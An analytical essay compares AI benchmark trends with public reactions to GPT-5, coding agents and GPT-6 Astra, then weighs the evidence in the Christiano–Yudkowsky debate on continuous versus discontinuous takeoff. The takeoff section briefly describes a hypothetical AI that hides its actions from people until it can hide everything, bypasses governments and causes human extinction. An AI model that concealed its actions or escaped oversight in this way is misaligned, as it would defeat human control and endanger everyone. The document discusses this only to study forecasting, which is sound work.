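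Other complaints had little to do with the model's best performance. ChatGPT now used a router, which chose the version of GPT-5 that answered each request. According to TechTalks, many users complained that it too often chose the faster, weaker version, even for questions that needed careful reasoning. Benchmark testers choose the version themselves, so their scores don't reflect the router's mistakes.

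OpenAI also withdrew older models that some people had treated as friends or therapists. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a similar attachment to Anthropic's Claude 3 models, whose mock funeral in San Francisco drew about 200 people five days before GPT-5 came out. The mourners missed the models' voice, which tests of mathematics and coding don't measure.

The critics were right that GPT-5 was no great leap over o3, but progress had not stalled. By 11 December the ECI record had risen five points to 155.1, again almost exactly on the trend.

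### Coding agents in late 2025

The opposite mismatch followed within months. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point. Willison (2026) described the models as improving incrementally but crossing "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming. LeadDev reported similar views, including that of the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who called the new releases "the tipping point".

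The general index shows no such tipping point. In its September 2026 edition, Opus 4.5 was slightly below GPT-5 and well below the industry trend. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, AI Power Rankings lists 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 76.3% for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 therefore failed about a fifth fewer tasks, which is a solid gain but not an obvious break.

A steady improvement can still change whether an agent is worth using. On a task with ten independent steps that must all be right, raising reliability per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from 35% to 90%. If the task takes an hour by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the user must start again by hand after a failure, then using the agent takes an average of 69 minutes at the lower reliability and 36 minutes at the higher.

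| Reliability per step | 90% | 93% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten steps are right | 35% | 48% | 60% | 74% | 90% |
| Average time with the agent (minutes) | 69 | 61 | 54 | 46 | 36 |
| Average time saved (minutes) | −9 | −1 | 6 | 14 | 24 |

The agent wastes time until it succeeds on half the tasks, which takes a reliability of about 93% per step. A programmer who tried it at 90% would have been sensible to give up. If they came back at 97%, the agent would seem to have gone from useless to useful, even if it had improved by the same small amount every month.

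This explains why one person's opinion can flip, but not why so many flipped within a few weeks. Programmers' tasks differ, and so does the time they need to check an agent's work, so their opinions should have flipped at different times. Fowler suggests that the Christmas break gave busy people a chance to try the new models during the same period. Opus 4.5 was also 67% cheaper, according to AI Power Rankings.

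The surrounding software may have mattered too. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, compared the experience to trying ChatGPT for the first time. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, he wrote that the improvement he felt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seemed to come at least several weeks after Opus 4.5's release on 24 November. He suspected that a small change to the product had produced a large gain, real or perceived.

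People's memories of the date are also unreliable. Willison and Fowler placed GPT-5.2 in November, but Epoch AI dates it to 11 December. The introduction to Willison's *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* names GPT-5.1 instead. Inside Anthropic, working habits had changed much earlier. *Latest and Greatest* reports that more than 80% of the company's engineers were using Claude Code daily by its public launch in February 2025.

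### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI presented the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a historic event. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and ended his briefing with the words quoted in the headline. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said the tests the company monitors during pretraining showed a larger step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than the step that led to Sol.

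The public indices moved much less. Astra was close to the ECI trend, despite its steep rise on ARC-AGI-3. On the version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in use at launch, it scored level with Sol and below Claude Fable 5.1.

The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this version of the index with one that dropped GPQA Diamond, which leading models had saturated, added two tests of office work and long documents, and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see. On the new version, Astra scored 53, six points more than Sol and level with Fable 5.1. Raschka warns that scores from different versions of this index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Astra's lead over Sol grew from zero to six points mainly because the tests changed. Still, neither version put Astra ahead of a rival model that was already out, which is hard to reconcile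 with a generational leap for the industry.

A score can also leave out things that users notice immediately, such as speed and cost. On part of OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on its new index at about 40% of the cost per task.

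Speed also has drawbacks. Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which rates models through head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have been stopping too early.

Early opinions were divided. Latent Space, whose writers had used Astra before launch, put it in a new class of models that could work as fully capable AI engineers. A researcher interviewed by Information Age called the hype misleading because it moved too fast from particular tests to claims about an AGI era. Her objection is good, but a near-trend score doesn't refute Brockman either, because OpenAI defines AGI as a threshold, and even a perfectly steady trend will eventually cross any threshold below its ceiling. His claim is about the level AI has reached. The indices are mainly evidence against a "generational leap", which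 is a claim about the size of the last step.

### How much weight to give public reactions

These reactions are nearly worthless as a measure of the pace of progress. The ECI frontier was close to the same straight line in August 2025, December 2025 and September 2026. Over that period the public mood went from disappointment to amazement, and OpenAI announced a new era. A forecaster who followed the mood would have lowered expectations after GPT-5, just before several months of progress at the usual fast pace.

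Many of the most vocal people also have a stake in the answer. Brockman was selling Astra. *Latest and Greatest* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that Claude Code running Opus 4.5 wrote every line of the 259 code changes he made in 30 days. He is unusually skilled at using his own product, so his experience is weak evidence of what an average programmer could do with it.

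The ECI hardly moved in late 2025, but that is not a good reason to dismiss what programmers noticed then. The index damps improvements confined to one skill, and many of its tests are short and tidy compared with real software work. More specialised evidence suggests that something did change. *TasteVal* found a break in research efficiency at GPT-5.2, and the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic dates from the same autumn. Neither result shows that coding agents crossed a threshold that November, but both make it more likely that programmers were noticing a real acceleration, and not only the effect of a good product and two free weeks to use it.

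The gap between benchmark scores and people's experience of the models may widen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is progressing faster than the tests meant to measure it. It also finds that as the leading models converge in ability, developers compete more on cost, reliability and usefulness.

What people do with a model is better evidence than what they say about it in launch week. ChatGPT's user numbers showed real demand, though not a more capable underlying model. There is some similar evidence for coding agents. In a later post, Willison described companies surprised by how much their staff were spending on language models, and took this as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic had found products people badly wanted. Continued spending is better evidence than programmers' excitement over Christmas, which can be picked up from other people, because an employer that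 keeps paying a growing bill has had time to check whether the work gets done.

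## What the record says about continuous and discontinuous takeoff

People who disagree about AI takeoff often agree that AI will end up far more capable than any human. They disagree about the years before that, especially about whether weaker systems will already have transformed the world. The benchmark record covers the start of that period, but it can support one side over the other only where they predict different benchmark results.

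### Rival accounts of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

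World output usually grows by 3% to 4% a year, which doubles it in about 20 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than normal growth. Output could also double in eight years, then in four, two and one, and the takeoff would still count as slow under his definition. A trend that speeds up is therefore not evidence against continuity in this sense.

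Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker one that transformed the economy, and collected the profits.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. One of his examples is the nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its strength after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A steady improvement in reactor design can therefore turn a shrinking reaction into a growing one.

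Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold, and he describes other thresholds in the world around it. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it does has reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting. He also expects regulation to keep moderately capable AI out of much of the economy, so world output would stay near its trend until AI can bypass governments. In his main scenario, output keeps growing about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

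Yudkowsky also cites chimpanzees and humans, which have had very different effects on the world despite having very similar brains. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting apes for the ability to build technology, so that ability could stay undeveloped and then appear suddenly. He argues that AI developers look for usefulness directly, so they should find weaker forms of it early. Yudkowsky replies that a small change still made a brain far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for. The human case is good evidence that a small change can produce a large gain in generality, but weaker evidence that AI developers will make that gain in one step, because they test and sell systems along the way.

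### What each side expects beforehand

Christiano commits himself to much more about the years before the decisive period than Yudkowsky does.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in a given field | rises gradually through the human range | may stagnate or leap |
| Coding assistants | improve steadily, with income perhaps doubling every year | neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him |
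| Investment | probably trillions of dollars before the decisive system | may be large, but the decisive system could be an odd prototype in a neglected corner |
| World output | very likely a year of 10% growth before the end | stays near its trend |

Christiano expects some charts to show jumps. He predicted that usefulness would rise steadily, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". He also allows for leaps in fields that have had little investment. On his account, DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expects few such leaps at the frontier of a crowded industry, where developers have already made the easy improvements. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history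 to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky said it would not much contradict his view if the decisive technology made no big jump on existing tasks at first but improved much faster on tasks that few people were watching. In that case, a composite benchmark index could rise smoothly while a leap was already under way. Christiano concluded that their deepest disagreement, over whether general intelligence has a simple core that developers could suddenly find, hardly led them to make different predictions in advance.

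### Leaps in past technologies

Both men appealed to history, and AI Impacts tried to count how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 trends, from building heights to the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and compared new records with linear or exponential extrapolations of earlier ones. It found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and five that clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead, but the earlier trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

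| Event | Size of the leap | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | about five times the weight of any earlier ship | one engineer's ambition; the ship ran at a loss for years |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | about four times the speed of the fastest liner | planes had become fast years before they had the range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 4,500 times as effective as TNT, against about twice for earlier explosives | a new source of energy, massive spending and a critical mass |
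| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | superconducts at over 90 kelvin, up from around 30 | a new class of materials, which also began a period of faster progress |

The transatlantic flight is a helpful comparison for Yudkowsky's side. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the whole distance. AI that needs frequent human help might similarly improve for years with little effect on the economy, then have a large effect once it can work alone.

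But a forecaster who tracked both the speed and the range of planes could have predicted the leap. Grace makes this point about the first intercontinental missiles. A missile must fly very fast to cross an ocean, so steady progress in rockets implied a future leap in how quickly a weapon could make the crossing. This is a reason to track separate AI abilities, such as how long a model can work without help, alongside a general index.

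Here too, the size of the jump depended on the choice of trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fitted the earlier ships better.

About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, clear discontinuity. Grace treats this as an upper limit because the researchers looked for cases where they suspected a leap. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports that AI Impacts collected data on a technology only after someone had suggested it and it had survived some initial research. These were strong candidates, so the share among ordinary technologies should be lower. In a count of 38 trends, AI Impacts lists 15 with a large discontinuity, but its definition of "large" doesn't require a clear earlier trend.

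The two AI trends Grace describes were fairly smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

These results also show that a short smooth record proves little. Large, clear discontinuities made up 1.4% of the new data points in the average trend. At that rate, there is a 79% chance of seeing none among the 17 ECI records set after GPT-4 up to June 2026. Even a technology as prone to leaps as AI Impacts' candidates would therefore usually look smooth over so few records.

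Sharp changes in the rate of progress often came with discontinuities. Grace found such changes in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. AI progress in late 2024 looks like a small example of this pattern, since the first reasoning models brought both a sudden jump and a faster trend.

### Continuity relative to compute and research effort

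In 2025 Google DeepMind based its plan for safe AGI partly on an assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort. The assumption does not cover calendar time. Google DeepMind thinks there is a significant chance that capability will make a large jump in a short time if AI takes over much of AI research. Research effort would jump too, so capability could still follow its usual relationship to the inputs.

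This assumption is weaker than Christiano's claim. A takeoff lasting a few weeks could satisfy it if automated researchers did decades of work in that time. Google DeepMind still considers it useful because AI could also speed up safety research. That depends on developers assigning enough of the automated researchers to safety and being able to trust them.

The assumption also allows for some surprises, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. A surprise would be too large if a model went from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Google DeepMind searched published research for tasks on which scores had risen from chance level to above 90%, and found only a few. In the two cases it describes, training compute had grown about tenfold or more. It also cites forecasts that predicted a model's average performance across 17 tasks to within one percentage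 point, using a twentieth of that model's compute.

By this standard, even GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is not the most worrying kind of jump, because OpenAI's previous model had already begun to score on the standard setup and Astra's result there was still far from reliable.

Google DeepMind regards threshold effects as the best argument against its assumption of continuity. Models might reach a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once, much as asking models to write out their reasoning starts to help only once they are large enough. But that threshold is the size at which written-out reasoning overtakes direct answers, and average performance with written-out reasoning improves smoothly with size. Since many technologies have thresholds but few have discontinuities, Google DeepMind expects the effect on AI to be small.

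This reply works for thresholds in model performance but is less convincing for Yudkowsky's reactor, where the measured quantity, the number of new neutrons per neutron, passes smoothly through the threshold while the output surges. A benchmark could similarly track a model's research skill smoothly without showing when AI research begins to sustain itself.

New training methods are harder to reconcile with the assumption that progress is continuous. Google DeepMind accepts that one could bring a discontinuous improvement, but thinks this unlikely. The reasoning training behind o1 came close to doing so, since it brought a large gain for little extra training compute.

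### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one thing they disagreed about, which was how likely an AI was to do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this contest, the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano wrote in early 2022, records the terms. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve a contest's hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at at least 16%.

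In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. According to a comment on his post, Christiano confirmed that a prediction market on the question should resolve as yes.

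Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance, and Christiano had given it 8%. If this bet is the only evidence, a reader who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the reader should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Together with his 8% forecast, this implies that he gave gold a probability of about 13% if takeoff would be hard and 6% if not. He planned a smaller change if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened in 2025.

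He also warned that the bet was weak evidence about continuity. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so even a leap there would have been compatible with his view. He had based his forecasts on a few hours' thought about a field he had never worked in. One commenter suggested that a win for Yudkowsky should increase the weight given to his view by a factor of only about 1.05, which would move a reader from 50% to 51%.

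The exam itself was uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Both companies' models solved the same five problems, which Chen rated between 5 and 25. Neither solved the sixth, which he rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. Epoch AI concluded that the main advance was in reliability, since the new models produced five complete proofs with a single submission for each.

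Progress toward gold was also more gradual than Christiano's low forecast might suggest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted before the contest that AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems a year earlier. Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but going from four problems to five in a year is little evidence of discontinuous progress.

### Weighing the record from 2023 to 2025

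A reader should update on an observation from the benchmark record by multiplying their earlier odds of continuous versus discontinuous takeoff by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if takeoff is continuous divided by its probability if takeoff is discontinuous. If both views make an observation 90% likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however striking the observation is.

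The table applies this to three observations, using invented probabilities. It divides discontinuous takeoff into two versions. In the "late leap" version, which is close to Yudkowsky's view, progress before the decisive system may look ordinary. In the "frequent leaps" version, general capability often jumps far ahead before that system arrives.

| Observation | Continuous | Late leap | Frequent leaps |
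|---|---|---|---|
| No very large leap on the composite index | 95% | 75% | 20% |
| Faster slope from 2024 | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Sharp gains on single benchmarks | 95% | 98% | 98% |

The steady index favours continuity over frequent leaps by a ratio of 4.75, but over a late leap by only 1.27, because a late leap leaves the earlier record smooth.

The faster slope is weak evidence for either view. Christiano expects growth to accelerate, and Yudkowsky's view allows almost any pace before takeoff. In the table, the faster slope is slightly more likely under the two discontinuous versions because Grace found that changes in pace and discontinuities often came together. The way the faster slope began counts slightly against Christiano's view, since he expects few cheap, large gains in a crowded industry. But other companies released comparable models within months, as he would expect.

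Sharp gains on single benchmarks are nearly useless as evidence about takeoff, because steady general progress produces them too.

If the three observations are independent, multiplying their ratios gives 1.12 in favour of continuity over a late leap and 4.2 in favour of continuity over frequent leaps. A reader who began with 50% on continuity in each comparison would move to 53% against a late leap and 81% against frequent leaps. Other reasonable probabilities would give different figures, but the record would still be much stronger evidence against frequent leaps than against one late leap.

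### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky's side can reply that all the data so far come from a period when humans did most AI research. Progress might be smooth only because people and institutions set its pace. If AI takes over that research, past smoothness will be a poor guide to future progress.

Christiano expects AI to take over research from people gradually. In his account, AI's contribution starts small but grows faster than the human contribution, so total progress speeds up as AI overtakes people. In the invented example below, human researchers contribute 100 units of progress per period, and AI's contribution doubles each period.

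| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contribution | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI contribution | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Total | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 | 420 |
| Increase in total | – | 9% | 17% | 29% | 44% | 62% |

The total never jumps, but AI goes from a tenth of the human contribution to well above it in four periods. The practical question is how long a period lasts. Christiano guessed that AI would take about a year to become twice as useful, so the handover would take about four years. Yudkowsky expected great self-improvement to follow mediocre self-improvement by perhaps a month, or possibly an hour.

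The 2026 data fall between these guesses. METR's time horizon and the compute multiplier in *TasteVal* have both been doubling every three to four months. If AI's contribution to research grew at the same rate, the handover would take little more than a year. This estimate is rough because research also needs computing power for experiments, and a model can improve at isolated tasks faster than it speeds up a whole laboratory.

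Even a continuous takeoff could be very short. Christiano discussed progress whose doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3. If the doubling time kept halving, any number of doublings would fit into two years. Physical limits would eventually end this acceleration, but society might have very little time to respond before then.

The acceleration at Anthropic is modest evidence for Christiano's account, since METR thought AI had probably driven much of it. Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would gradually automate AI research, whereas Yudkowsky said full automation sounded like something that would happen only "after the end of the world". But Yudkowsky's scenarios also included early systems that helped with research, so partial automation doesn't contradict him.

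Claude Mythos Preview resembled Yudkowsky's powerful prototype in one respect, since Anthropic's staff used it before the public knew what it could do. But in general ability, it and Claude Fable 5.2 were each at most months ahead of the industry's trend, a far smaller lead than the leap he describes. Both models fit a continuous takeoff more naturally, but they don't rule out a sudden leap later.

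### Predictions that never differ in advance

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as evidence that the world is less smooth than his opponents think. Christiano mainly objected that Yudkowsky was claiming credit for past surprises he hadn't predicted. He argued that a view deserves credit only if it ruled something out beforehand. The two were still arguing about the size of AlphaGo's jump in a later conversation, published as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

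The view that AI will make a sudden leap late in its development may be true even if it makes no distinctive predictions before then. Before the first working reactor, measurements of power output would not have shown what would happen once the chain reaction sustained itself, but the physics was right. Physicists could also calculate where the threshold lay and measure how close they were. Nobody has done this for AI that improves itself, so the case for a late leap rests on general arguments and analogies, and smooth benchmark scores neither confirm nor refute it.

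The same objection limits what supporters of continuous takeoff can claim. Christiano's definition is based on world output, which is not yet close to doubling in four years. By that standard, takeoff has not started, and the record so far covers only the period before it.

Before the end, Christiano and Yudkowsky differ most clearly on economic growth. Christiano thought a year of 10% growth very likely, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's prediction than his own. If their views gave it probabilities of 80% and 20% respectively, observing it would favour Christiano by four to one, far more than the benchmark record favours continuity over a late leap. If AI instead came to outperform the best researchers while the economy grew at its usual pace, the evidence would shift towards Yudkowsky, even if every benchmark trend had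 stayed smooth.
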